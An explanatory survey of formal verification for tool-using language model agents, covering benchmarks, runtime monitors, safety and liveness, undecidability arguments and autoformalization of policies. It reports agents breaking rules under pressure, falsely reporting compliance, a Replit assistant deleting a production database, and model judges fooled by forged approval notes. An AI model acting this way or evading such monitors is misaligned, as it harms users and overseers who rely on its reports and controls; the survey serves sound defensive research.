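# Formal verification combined with large language models for trustworthy AI agents

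## Language model agents, formal methods and the proposal to combine them

Formal verification means proving, with mathematics that a machine can check, that a system meets an exactly stated requirement. The proof holds for every case the statement covers, including cases nobody thought to test. Engineers have long applied it to aircraft software, medical devices and other systems where failure is intolerable. A large language model, by contrast, is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is, using patterns from its training data. Combining the two became a pressing question once companies let language models take actions such as moving money and changing records, because a model that usually follows the rules can still do a lot of damage when it doesn't.

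### An agent that handles orders

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a simulated shop with 500 customers, 1,000 orders, a written policy and fifteen tools, seven of which can change the shop's database. In one task a simulated customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and swap two other items for cheaper ones. The surrounding software gives the model the policy, a description of each tool and the conversation so far. The model produces a tool call, which is a structured request, in this case to look up the order. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The policy allows one return or one exchange on a delivered order, so Davis cannot have both. A good agent works out that the return saves her 54.04 and the exchange 41.64, tells her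 so, and waits for her to confirm. It then calls the return tool with the order number, the item and the payment method for the refund.

Yao and colleagues built some of the policy into the tools, which return an error if a payment method isn't in the customer's profile, whatever the model wrote. Other rules exist only in the prompt. Only the model's own behaviour makes the agent wait for Davis to say yes. If it doesn't wait, the database ends up exactly the same, so the benchmark's scoring misses the violation, as Yao and colleagues point out.

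Stating a rule in the prompt makes an agent more likely to follow it but does not guarantee that it will, and a plain agent has no component that checks tool calls against the rule before they run. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) traces a class of failures to this reliance on the model to apply every relevant rule before every change to the database. On the study's airline tasks, 78% of the observed failures were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong and no error message appeared.

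Models have become much better at such work. Sierra, the company that built τ-bench, reports that leading models in 2026 routinely succeed on more than 80% of its retail, airline and telecom tasks on the first try. But a shop needs an agent to handle the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure this. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) ran an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through the retail tasks four times each. The agent succeeded in 80% of single attempts, but in all four attempts on only 60% of tasks. (If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the failures are partly concentrated on certain tasks.) These figures count every kind of failure. On the telecom tasks in which the agent has to prevent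 a forbidden change, the figures were 72% and 44%.

Switching off the deliberate randomness in a model's output does not fix this. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times per task, using temperature zero where the model has that setting, which should make it pick the most probable continuation every time. Outcomes still differed between runs. Floating-point rounding and server load can be enough to change a result. The study also found markedly fewer rule violations in the newest models, and the most common remaining violations were wrong charges and refunds. It cites a rare but serious failure in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

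Where a rule appears also affects whether agents follow it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open-weight models office tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule. Agents broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it and in 32.2% when it was in an internal document they had to consult. The second figure rose to 43.6% when the surrounding software pressed them to finish. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under this pressure, the rule had already appeared on the agent's screen, so overlooking it explains almost none of them. Every task forces a conflict between goal and rule, so the rates do not measure how often a deployed agent would misbehave. The models differed widely under pressure, with the worst breaking document rules in 89.7% of runs and the best in 1.0% (two of 194).

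Agents find long policies even harder to follow. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on work governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages and checks the results with code. The best of thirty configurations, built on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met every criterion in 36.2% of trials. Most of the criteria concern work the agent should have done, and allowing one miss per trial roughly doubles the top scores, so the benchmark measures thoroughness as much as obedience. In some of the odder failures, agents performed a required check and then acted against its result, or reported compliance they had not achieved.

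Suppose a future model passes all these tests. If an agent breaks a rule with probability p in each conversation, the probability of n conversations without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Even after a thousand clean test conversations, p could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, or 3,000 violations in a million conversations. This estimate applies only if real customers resemble the test customers. An attacker who plants instructions in a document for the agent to read (prompt injection) looks for inputs that the tests left out.

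### The formal methods toolkit

A proof needs an exact statement to prove, and supplying one is the job of a specification. A person (or, increasingly, a model) takes a rule in ordinary language and produces a formula with a single meaning. Kang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a customer-service agent goes wrong, by doing something forbidden and by skipping a step in the procedure, and the formulas for the two look different. For the shop they might read:

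    amount ≤ paid(order)
    (not refund) W identity_checked

The top line restricts a single tool call. The bottom line is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time, and W stands for "weak until". It means that no refund happens before the identity check succeeds, and if the check never succeeds, no refund ever happens. Any specification may miss what the policy's author meant, and no tool can settle that by calculation because the author's intention is not a formula.

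Theorem proving starts from definitions of the system and a statement about it, and ends with a proof that a machine has checked step by step. Suppose the refund tool rejects any call that would bring the total refunded above the amount paid. Then the total never exceeds the amount paid, after any number of calls. The proof is by induction. The total starts at zero, an accepted call keeps it within the limit, and a rejected call leaves it unchanged. These few lines cover infinitely many sequences of calls, which testing cannot do. People write such proofs in software called proof assistants, mainly Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. However, somebody has to find the proof, and failing to find one does not show whether the statement is true.

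Researchers have formally verified whole systems. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program prescribes. seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, with proofs that its code meets its specification and keeps certain security properties. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who published the seL4 proof in 2009, estimated that it took about twenty person-years for some 8,700 lines of C. Because verification takes so much work, almost nobody verifies ordinary business software, especially when its rules change often, as with a returns policy that a company revises every quarter.

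Model checking replaces the search for a proof with a check of every state the system can reach. The user supplies a property and a description of the system as a set of states with the possible moves between them. The model checker reports either that the property holds or a sequence of steps that breaks it, such as opening a return, canceling it, opening an exchange and collecting two refunds. Engineers value that sequence because it shows them what to repair. The trouble is that the number of states doubles with every yes-or-no fact in the description, so thirty such facts make about a billion states. People therefore simplify the description, and the result then holds for the simplified version.

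An SMT solver takes a set of logical and arithmetical conditions and determines whether any values satisfy them all at once. To test a rule, one asks the solver for values that break it. Suppose the rule is that a shop's refund must not exceed what the customer paid. The customer paid price plus shipping minus a discount, but the shop refunds price plus shipping. The solver finds that with a price of 40, shipping of 5 and a discount of 10, the customer paid 35 and gets back 45. If the shop also subtracts the discount from the refund, no such values exist, and the absence of a solution proves that the rule holds for all prices. Solvers do this in milliseconds for many practical problems. For some kinds of arithmetic, such as products of unknown whole numbers, no method can always decide whether a solution exists, and a solver may run out of time or return "unknown".

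A runtime monitor checks the agent's current execution rather than all possible ones. It reads the trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and their results, and compares each new event with the specification. For the identity rule, it needs to store only one bit, which starts at "unchecked" and flips after a successful check. A refund call that arrives before then is a violation, which the monitor can block. This takes little computation and requires no understanding of the model that produced the call. But a monitor can use only what the trace contains, and it cannot enforce that something good eventually happens. For example, no finite trace can show that "every approved refund reaches the customer" is false, because the money might still arrive later.

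### The roadmap

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024) set out a programme for combining formal methods with language models in *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods*. They made the case more briefly at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in *Trustworthy AI Agents Require the Integration of Large Language Models* (2025), arguing that trustworthy agents need both. They reason that each could supply what the other lacks, because language models are flexible but offer no guarantee of correctness, while formal tools offer that guarantee but demand expertise, scale badly and cope poorly with changing everyday tasks.

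In one direction, formal methods make a model's output more reliable. The model translates a question, such as when to schedule a meeting, into constraints, a solver does the reasoning, and the model puts the answer back into ordinary language. Logic can also generate tests. A program can derive that Lyon is in Europe from the facts that Lyon is in France and France is in Europe, then turn the result into a question, so no person has to write the answer key.

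Language models, in turn, make formal tools usable. They can draft the description that a model checker needs and repair it when the checker finds a fault, as Zhang and colleagues illustrate with a car that locks its own key inside. They can also help with proofs. Sledgehammer, an automatic helper for the proof assistant Isabelle, typically picks about 1,000 possibly useful lemmas out of tens of thousands before it starts searching. Zhang and colleagues propose having a language model describe every lemma in plain words, so that the search could use their meaning. They also want the model to explain the purpose of each proof step beside it, so that a person or a program can use the explanation when the step fails.

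They are more cautious about verifying the language model itself. They give three reasons why models are hard to verify, and propose runtime monitoring as the workable long-term way to analyse model behaviour, a middle course between full verification and testing, which is broad but not rigorous. They concede that most existing monitors of model output check informal properties, such as whether a model gives stable answers when asked again. The monitors they cite examine the text a model writes. A tool call is much easier to monitor because it has a name and a few typed fields, while "factually consistent" has no agreed formula.

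### Program synthesis by refinement

Program synthesis, which produces a program from a specification, combines the two directions. Zhang and colleagues base their approach to it on stepwise refinement, a method decades older than language models. A programmer treats the specification as a program that no computer can run yet and replaces it piece by piece with code. Each replacement must preserve every guarantee of the previous version.

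The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's notion of a weakest precondition makes that requirement exact. For a program P and a condition Q on the final state, wp(P, Q) is the weakest condition on the starting state under which P is certain to finish with Q true. For an assignment x := e it is easy to compute: take Q and write e wherever x stands. A program P refines a specification S, written S ⊑ P, when

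    wp(S, Q) ⇒ wp(P, Q)   for every condition Q.

Wherever S guarantees a result, P guarantees it too. Here is one step for the refund tool:

    refund : [ asked ≥ 0 and paid ≥ 0 ,  0 ≤ refund ≤ paid ]
    ⊑  refund := min(asked, paid)

The upper line is a specification that allows only the variable refund to change, assumes the left-hand condition at the start and requires the right-hand one at the end. For a specification of this form, the definition requires only one check, that the assumption implies wp(P, requirement). Substituting min(asked, paid) for refund in the requirement gives 0 ≤ min(asked, paid) ≤ paid. The right half always holds, and the left half holds exactly when neither number is negative, which is the assumption, so the step is sound. The simpler code refund := asked fails because it needs asked ≤ paid, which the assumption does not guarantee. A customer who paid 40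 and asks for 100 is a counterexample. The code refund := 0 passes because the specification does not require that customers get their money back.

Larger specifications need many such steps. A common one splits the task into two smaller tasks by inserting a halfway condition between them. Choosing this condition takes ingenuity, and a language model can suggest one. A solver or proof assistant then checks the resulting implication mechanically, so a bad suggestion wastes time but does not corrupt the result. Refinement is also transitive, so if every step passes, the final program refines the original specification.

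### What the proposal left open

Zhang and colleagues claim that the combination is necessary and support the claim with worked illustrations. They report no success rates for the combined agents they sketch and no comparison with an agent that lacks the formal part. The illustrations also use GPT-4o and ChatGPT-3.5, which are now old. *Trustworthy AI Agents Require the Integration of Large Language Models*, the manuscript submitted to ICML, includes a factorial program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, as an example of code that the verifier checks for all inputs. However, the program's postcondition calls the method it specifies, and Dafny does not allow method calls in specifications, so the verifier would reject the program as printed before checking anything. This error does not undermine the idea, but the example only describes a workflow that somebody might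 build and provides no evidence of how well it performs.

The same manuscript sketches a pipeline that runs from a user's request through automatic translation, model checking, proof and testing to a "verified action". If the language model writes down the wrong requirement during translation, every later step can work correctly and still certify the wrong action. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this in their example with the proof assistant Coq, where the user has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original sentence.

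They also respond to four alternative views, each of which would rely on a single approach. They argue that reasoning in natural language is intuitive but doesn't guarantee that the steps follow. Expert systems, which use the hand-written rules of earlier AI, usually treat anything their rules don't state as false and adapt badly to an open world. Language models alone produce false facts and vary from run to run, and letting them look things up in documents improves their factual accuracy more than their logic. Formal methods alone are limited by the growth in the number of states, the work of writing specifications, and environments that nobody can fully formalise.

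These replies are fair, but each answers a position that the word "alone" makes easy to refute. Most engineers would probably object instead that an ordinary if-statement in the refund tool is enough. They would be largely right about the rule that a refund may not exceed the payment. τ-bench enforces some of its rules that way, and an agent cannot override the check. Formal methods have more to offer when dozens of rules might contradict each other, when a rule concerns the order of events across a long conversation, or when the shop needs to know that no other tool reaches the same database without passing the check.

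## What a guarantee about an agent consists of

A guarantee about an agent is a conditional theorem. If certain premises hold, no trace that the system can produce violates the specification. With φ for the specification and t ⊨ φ for "trace t satisfies φ", it has the form

    premises  ⇒  t ⊨ φ   for every trace t of the system

A proof assistant or a solver checks that the conclusion follows from the premises. The premises concern servers, databases and people's intentions, so somebody has to establish them in other ways, such as reviewing code or asking the manager who wrote the policy. "The system" means the model together with its tools and any monitor, so the theorem can hold even though nobody can predict what the model will do, as with the refund tool's limit.

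### The premises

The specification has to match what people meant. A manager who writes "never refund more than was paid" means the total, but the formula amount ≤ paid(order) restricts each call separately. It therefore permits three refunds of 40 on a single payment of 40, so the shop could refund 80 too much even if the proof about the formula is correct.

The facts given to the checker must also be true. If the agent takes the amount paid from a customer's email instead of the payment records, the customer can set the limit that the checker enforces. More expressive rules make this harder to ensure. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that rules relating several events or their timing discriminate better, but depend on parts of the trace that an attacker can write to.

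Every consequential action has to pass through the check, a requirement that security engineers call complete mediation. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The rule works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, including obscure ones. Similarly, a shop that checks its agent's refund tool still has a gap if the agent can issue store credit through an unchecked tool.

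The checker must be sound, meaning it accepts only what satisfies the specification. The agent must also be unable to alter the checker. Otherwise, an agent that can run shell commands might edit the rules file or reset the counter of earlier refunds.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) states its premises unusually openly. Tether monitors coding agents that run arbitrary shell commands. It runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and translates them into abstract actions such as "copy" or "upload". It makes the command's effects permanent only if the policy permits those actions. Policies are Lean definitions, so policy writers can prove, for example, that a policy never allows network access after the agent reads a sensitive file. Sistla and colleagues assume that an attacker may control the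 agent and know the policy but cannot bypass or change the monitor. Their trusted base includes the operating system's kernel, the tracing layer, the network proxy, the translation into abstract actions, and Lean itself. The proofs concern abstract actions, so they protect the real machine only if the translation misses nothing. The team tested the translation with fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs, but did not prove it correct.

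On two benchmarks of coding agents, Tether blocked every attack that was in scope. The scope excludes attacks that break no data-flow rule and runs that touched state Tether doesn't trace, such as databases and background processes, though Tether can detect these and block them at the boundary. The 100% block rate therefore covers only cases where the premises hold.

### Soundness and completeness

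A checker is complete if it accepts everything that satisfies the specification. Soundness and completeness are each easy to get alone. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. An unsound refund checker loses money, while an incomplete one turns away customers who deserve a refund.

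Tether deliberately gives up some completeness. If a script reads one file and then writes another, the monitor treats the second file as containing data from the first, even though the script may have written something unrelated. Because of this and similar caution, Tether wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found no approach that was sound, complete and scalable while also tying its formal terms to their real meaning and keeping the agent useful.

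### Safety and liveness

Whether anyone can enforce a rule depends on its logical form. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property P as a set of infinite traces, counting a run that ends as one that repeats its final state forever. They define two classes:

    Safety:    every trace outside P has a finite beginning
               that no continuation can bring back into P
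    Liveness:  every finite beginning has some continuation in P

Informally, safety means that something bad never happens, and liveness means that something good eventually happens. The identity rule is a safety property because if a refund precedes the identity check, no later step can undo the violation. The rule that every approved refund reaches the customer is a liveness property. In this technical sense, a safety property need not involve harm, so "the agent never says thank you" is also a safety property.

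Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, a correct program never finishes with a wrong answer (safety) and eventually finishes (liveness). One proves safety by finding a fact that every step preserves, as in the induction on the refund total. Proving liveness usually means finding a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever, such as the number of items left to process.

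A monitor that can only watch a run and halt it can enforce only safety properties. Schneider derives this from three limits on such a monitor. It observes a single run, so it cannot enforce a rule that compares runs. It has no information about the future, so it must stop a run that is unacceptable so far, even if later steps would have made it acceptable, because the run might end there. When it rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps. Any policy that can be enforced within these limits meets the definition of a safety property. In Schneider's example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver it.

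Some safety properties also can't be enforced by halting the agent. "No customer waits more than sixty seconds for a reply" is a safety property because a violation can't be undone, but a customer who is waiting when the agent is halted will keep waiting.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the result to agents whose actions cannot be undone. A gate decides on each tool call before it runs. It must let no violation through, and it must never block or change an action in a run that complies. Ray proves that a gate can do both exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate can compute which finite beginnings of a run are still acceptable. A gate therefore cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it cannot recall a payment that has gone out, and blocking the payment would interfere with runs in which the confirmation would have come.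 A monitor can enforce this rule if it can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives and the agent can continue without the payment's result.

### Four rules put to the test

"Never refund more than was paid" is a safety property that a monitor can enforce with one counter per order. Ray's spending cap works the same way, adding up what each recipient has received and comparing the sum with a limit before each transfer. The refund monitor needs the amount paid, from a source the customer can't write to, and a record of every refund through every channel. But if the bank carries out a refund, its reply gets lost, and the agent tries again, the trace shows one success even though the customer received two payments. The monitor should therefore count each attempt as a refund until the attempt is confirmed to have failed.

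"Never reveal customer data" has at least two readings. It may mean that no email containing personal data goes to a recipient outside an approved list. That is a safety property, but someone or something must decide whether a text contains personal data, and Ray leaves this to a fallible judge. The rule may also mean that outsiders can infer nothing about the data from what the agent does. Suppose an agent offers a discount only to customers whose file contains a complaint. No single message reveals anything, but anyone who compares offers can work out who complained. The strict form of this second reading is called non-interference. It concerns what the agent would have done with different data, so no single trace can satisfy or violate it. Monitors therefore enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's ban on sending anything after reading a file, which also blocks some harmless messages.

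"Finish the task" is a liveness property, and a monitor cannot help an agent finish by halting it. Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property but does not enable the monitor to do the work. The monitor can enforce a related rule that the agent never reports a return as complete until the order's record shows it. It needs access to the database as well as the conversation to check this.

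No formula over an agent's tool calls can fully express "do no harm". A trace records that an agent sent an email, but not what the recipient did after reading it. Whether the outcome counts as harm also depends on what would have happened otherwise, and some harm comes from failing to act. People can formalize parts of the rule, such as "send nothing after the user withdraws permission", and a monitor can enforce those parts.

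### The undecidability objection

Some critics argue that mathematics rules out any guarantees about capable AI. They rely mainly on Rice's theorem (1951), which covers any property of what programs do, rather than how their code looks, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has such a property.

Moser and colleagues prove a version of this by constructing a program that the checker misjudges. In the shop example, if a procedure V always determines whether a program over-refunds, a classical theorem of Stephen Kleene's lets us write a program q that runs V on q's own code. If V accepts q as safe, q refunds 100 on an order of 40, so V is unsound. If V rejects q, q does nothing, so V is incomplete.

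Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a very broad version of the objection in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The paper argues that no algorithm can certify a highly general AI in a way that is at once infallible, complete and tractable, and that none can determine in general whether certified safety will survive the system's next change to itself. The mathematics is standard, but it rests on conditions that an agent's builder need not accept.

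One condition is that the program be arbitrary. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) starts from Rice's theorem and concludes that designers should assemble systems from parts with proven properties, using operations that preserve those properties. The refund tool is a small example, and its proof took a few lines. Gumbau Mezquita grants that one can verify a single fixed system at a given moment, but replies that this doesn't certify every finite configuration the system might later become. That is true, but a shop runs one configuration at a time and can refuse to switch to the next until somebody has verified it.

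Rice's theorem also concerns checkers that are both sound and complete. A checker may instead reject any program it cannot prove safe. In proof-carrying code, which Schneider describes, a program comes with a proof that it follows the policy, and the host checks the proof before running the program. Such a host rejects q, which then does nothing, so the host has rejected a harmless program without running a harmful one.

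Limiting every program to a fixed number of steps makes the question decidable, since one could try all inputs. But Melo and colleagues note that L bits of input give 2^L cases. For a hundred characters of text at eight bits each, that is about 10^241. Decidability alone is therefore little help. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) emphasizes the amount of computation required, but concedes that this argument doesn't make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

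A monitor avoids most of the difficulty because it checks one proposed action at a time and doesn't have to predict what the model will do. Melo and colleagues describe a general version, in which a judge function examines each output and software replaces any that it rejects. They warn that a model that always halts may not halt inside an agent's loop, so they impose a limit on the loop too. They do not specify how to define the judge function, which is the hard part of enforcing a rule like "do no harm".

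Questions about the rules themselves can also be undecidable. Ray proves that no procedure can always tell whether a set of rules ever forbids anything if the rules can raise and lower two counters and test them for zero. The question stays decidable if counters only rise and each is compared with a fixed number, and such rules can still express spending caps and withdrawn permissions.

### Agents that change themselves

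An agent that rewrites its own code or prompts produces a new program to verify each time. Moser and colleagues study an automatic gate that should accept an update exactly when it is a real improvement. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can be both sound and complete in general, and they formalize the main theorems in Lean. Hiding the gate's code only makes it harder to find a bad update that gets through. A gate that requires a proof of improvement is sound but rejects infinitely many real improvements. The theorems do not cover gates that use human input.

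Testing under a time limit restores both properties, but only for the test score. Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks, but all too slowly to count, so it scores 0. Each update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. Each update passes the gate correctly, because it raises the score. After five updates, the agent scores 5 but can solve only five of the ten tasks. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer limit.

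Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, compares gates that classify updates as safe or unsafe with gates that require a proof. Let δₙ be the chance of accepting an unsafe update at step n and TPRₙ the chance of accepting a safe one. The sum of the δₙ should stay finite, so that risk is bounded, and the sum of the TPRₙ should be infinite, so that improvement never stops. If safe and unsafe updates overlap in the features that the classifier uses, then

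    TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β   with β < 1

When δₙ shrinks like 1/nᵖ with p > 1, this bound (given a condition on the overlap) makes both sums finite, and improvement eventually stops. Some schedules that shrink more slowly avoid this. A sound proof gate has δₙ = 0 and can keep accepting updates, but it needs a method that can prove a reasonable fraction of safe updates safe. Scrivens's method accepted 35% of them on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and its soundness there depended on estimated constants.

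An agent can also improve while the check on its results stays the same. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) proves that if an update widens neither the agent's permissions nor what the checker accepts, the new agent cannot get results accepted for tasks that the old permissions and checker excluded, however well it searches. In an experiment on repairing small logic programs, feedback from the checker cut the average number of checks from 1,094 to about 10 but made no additional target reachable. A shop can therefore switch to a stronger model and keep its refund check without redoing the proof, although a stronger model may also be better at getting around the check.

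### Proofs, tests, opinions and dispositions

Unlike a proof, a test covers only the cases it runs, and according to Lu, passing a test suite certifies only that suite's condition. Tests are still the usual way to check premises that no proof covers, as with Tether's translation of commands.

A model's opinion that an action is acceptable is also evidence, whether the model judges its own output or another's. Ray had 23 model judges score 132 instructions, 35 of them attacks. When Ray calibrated one of the better judges, Google's small Gemma-2-9B, to miss at most a tenth of the attacks, it blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. That rate is partly due to the small number of attacks available for calibration. Adding a short note that an administrator had approved the request raised the miss rate of eight out of eleven judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. Such measurements can support only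 a probabilistic guarantee, like the bound from a thousand clean test conversations.

Taking the majority verdict from repeated calls to one model judge helps less than it seems to, because the calls share the model's systematic errors. If each verdict were independent and right at least two times in three, a majority of N verdicts would be wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18), which is 0.4% for 101 verdicts. But if the model consistently mistakes a forged approval for a real one, the majority verdict will be wrong too, however many calls are made.

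A trained disposition is a tendency a model acquires in training, such as declining to reveal personal data. It changes the probability of a violation but does not rule one out. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* adds that training optimizes imperfect stand-ins for what people want. Still, a disposition operates in situations for which nobody wrote a rule, and compliance with "do no harm" has to rely mostly on it.

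## Turning written requirements into formal specifications

A team needs a day for a meeting. David is free on Monday or Tuesday, Emma on Tuesday or Wednesday, and Alex only on Tuesday or Thursday, so the answer is Tuesday. In their roadmap, Zhang, Cai and colleagues have a language model translate this request into constraints for the SMT solver Z3, with one true-or-false variable for each person and day. The model's first attempt amounts to this:

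    David_Mon or David_Tue
    Emma_Tue or Emma_Wed
    Alex_Tue or Alex_Thu
    on at least one day, all three are free

These constraints don't rule out the other days. Z3 may pick any values that satisfy them, so it can make David free on Monday and Thursday, Emma on Tuesday and Thursday, and Alex on Thursday, and return Thursday as the meeting day. The solver is sound and has made no mistake, but the constraints don't express the intended problem.

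The repair adds the missing days: David is not free on Wednesday or Thursday, Emma is not free on Monday or Thursday, and Alex is not free on Monday or Wednesday. This leaves Tuesday as the only common day. The repaired version still doesn't treat "or" as English does. "Free on Monday or Tuesday" means that David can make either day, but the constraint only requires him to be free on one of them. This makes no difference for this request, but if all three people were free on Monday and Tuesday, the program could print only Monday when it should list every day that suits everyone.

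Autoformalization is the use of a model to translate ordinary language into a formal language. Any proof or monitor that relies on the translation inherits its errors.

### Well-formed translations and correct ones

A translation is syntactically correct if the formal tool accepts it as well formed. It is semantically correct if it holds in exactly the situations that satisfy the requirement as its author intended. The first set of meeting constraints is syntactically correct but semantically wrong. A program can check syntax instantly, but to check meaning it needs something to compare the translation with.

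Benchmark designers avoid this by starting from a formal version and deriving the English from it. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) does this for PDDL, the standard input language of automated planners. A PDDL task has two files. The domain file lists the kinds of facts and actions that exist, and the problem file gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. The model receives the domain file and an English description and must write the problem file. The benchmark has 145,918 pairs of descriptions and problem files, generated from templates in three toy worlds: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

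Two correct problem files can look different, so comparing their text doesn't work. Planetarium's checker first turns each file into a graph that links every fact to the objects it mentions. It then completes the goals by adding every fact that must be true in any reachable state that meets them. With only two blocks, for instance, the goal "A is on B" implies that B is on the table, nothing is on A and the robot's hand is empty, so a file that states all four facts has the same goal as one that states only "A is on B". Finally, the checker looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the two graphs identical. Zuo and colleagues prove that this procedure accepts a pair exactly when the two problems are equivalent. However, somebody has to program the goal-completion step for each domain.

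In 2024, 96.1% of the problem files that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote were valid PDDL and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% were correct. The best fine-tuned model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, reached 34.2%. Many of the errors occurred because the models declared types for the objects, as published versions of these domains often do, although the domain file they were given had no types. Accuracy rose a lot when the scoring ignored types. The low scores are therefore partly a result of the models writing PDDL from memory, and they understate how well the models interpreted the English.

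Dantas and colleagues still use these figures as their main evidence that specification is the bottleneck for safe agents, but newer models do far better. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on about 60 Planetarium tasks and on 60 harder problems involving durations or numerical quantities. Its pipeline accepts a translation if it parses, fits the domain file, yields a valid plan, and a second model, the critic, finds it faithful to the English. Otherwise, the pipeline returns the errors to the translating model, which gets up to two more attempts.

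| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium: correct on first attempt | 18.3% | 93.2% | 96.7% |
| Planetarium: accepted by the pipeline in the end | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Planetarium: correct in the end | 26.7% | 93.2% | 100% |
| Durations and numbers: accepted in the end | 50.0% | 98.3% | 93.3% |
| Durations and numbers: exact match with the reference | 0% | 6.7% | 25.0% |

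The sample is small and differs from the 2024 test set, but those factors can't explain a jump from about 25% to over 90%. The remaining errors are worrying because the pipeline didn't catch them. For GPT-5.5, it accepted all 59 translations it completed, although four described a different problem from the one in the text. The results in the bottom row may look worse than they are. No equivalence checker exists for those domains, so Rosa and colleagues counted a translation as a match only if it had the same objects, facts, goal and quantity to optimize as the reference, apart from names. A correct translation can fail that test, and it is not known how many did.

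Planetarium also makes the task easier than it is for someone building an agent. As *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out, Planetarium fixes the domain in advance, so the model never has to decide which facts and actions the description should contain. Another benchmark, Text2World, tests whether models can write the domain, but it supplies descriptions of the facts and doesn't check that the resulting plans can be carried out.

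### Rules about order

Many of an agent's rules concern the order of events, which calls for temporal logic. Take "check the customer's identity before a refund". A correct translation and a plausible wrong one are:

    (not refund) W identity_checked
    always (refund ⇒ eventually identity_checked)

Both formulas are well formed and connect refunds with identity checks, but an agent that pays the refund and then checks the customer's identity violates the upper formula and satisfies the lower one. The lower formula is also a liveness property, so a monitor that can only halt the agent cannot enforce it.

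Dantas and colleagues describe several tools meant to reduce such errors. NL2LTL matches a sentence to one of a fixed set of templates, such as "A must come before B", and fills in the blanks. The formula is always well formed, but a requirement that fits none of the templates can't be translated. nl2spec prompts the user to clarify ambiguous requirements. Hierarchical decomposition splits a long requirement into simpler parts. For "after a failed payment, don't retry until the customer agrees, unless the failure was a timeout", a model could translate the ban, the event that lifts it and the exception separately. ClarifySTL uses dialogue to clarify rules for physical quantities over time, such as a temperature that must drop below a limit within five seconds.

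According to the review, leading models produce well-formed temporal formulas more than 90% of the time, but they get the meaning right much less often. Decomposition and questions to the user help but do not solve the problem, and no study in the review reports a semantic error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks. Most of the translation studies it covers date from 2023 to 2025, and the Planetarium results show that such figures go out of date quickly.

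### Compiling a policy document into rules

A company's policy for its agent is usually a document of several pages, written for people. Two systems from 2026 turn such documents into rules that software can enforce on each tool call, and a third instead derives its rules from tool descriptions, sample tasks and observed attacks. All three use a language model to propose rules and ordinary software to check them, but each system checks for different things.

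*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a way to generate rules in Cedar, Amazon Web Services' language for deciding who may do what. A program first converts the descriptions of the agent's tools into a schema, a list of the actions and data fields that rules may mention, so a rule about a nonexistent tool fails immediately. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then reads the schema, the agent's instructions and the policy document and writes candidate rules. Cedar's own analysis software (the "hard critic") checks for syntax errors, schema violations, contradictions and rules that can never have any effect. A smaller Gemini model (the "soft critic") judges whether the rules match the policy document. Gemini 3 Pro then tries again, using the feedback from both critics.

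Mondl and colleagues tested this on MedAgentBench, where agents work with electronic medical records. An earlier team had written an 88-rule policy for the benchmark and programmed 23 of the rules by hand. The pipeline covers more than those 23, although the paper doesn't give the number. Some further rules came from the earlier team's program code because they couldn't be derived from the policy text. The researchers then replayed recorded runs through the Cedar rules. Cedar still blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs that the 23 hand-written rules already protected, including 85 of the 86 that tried to change a record.

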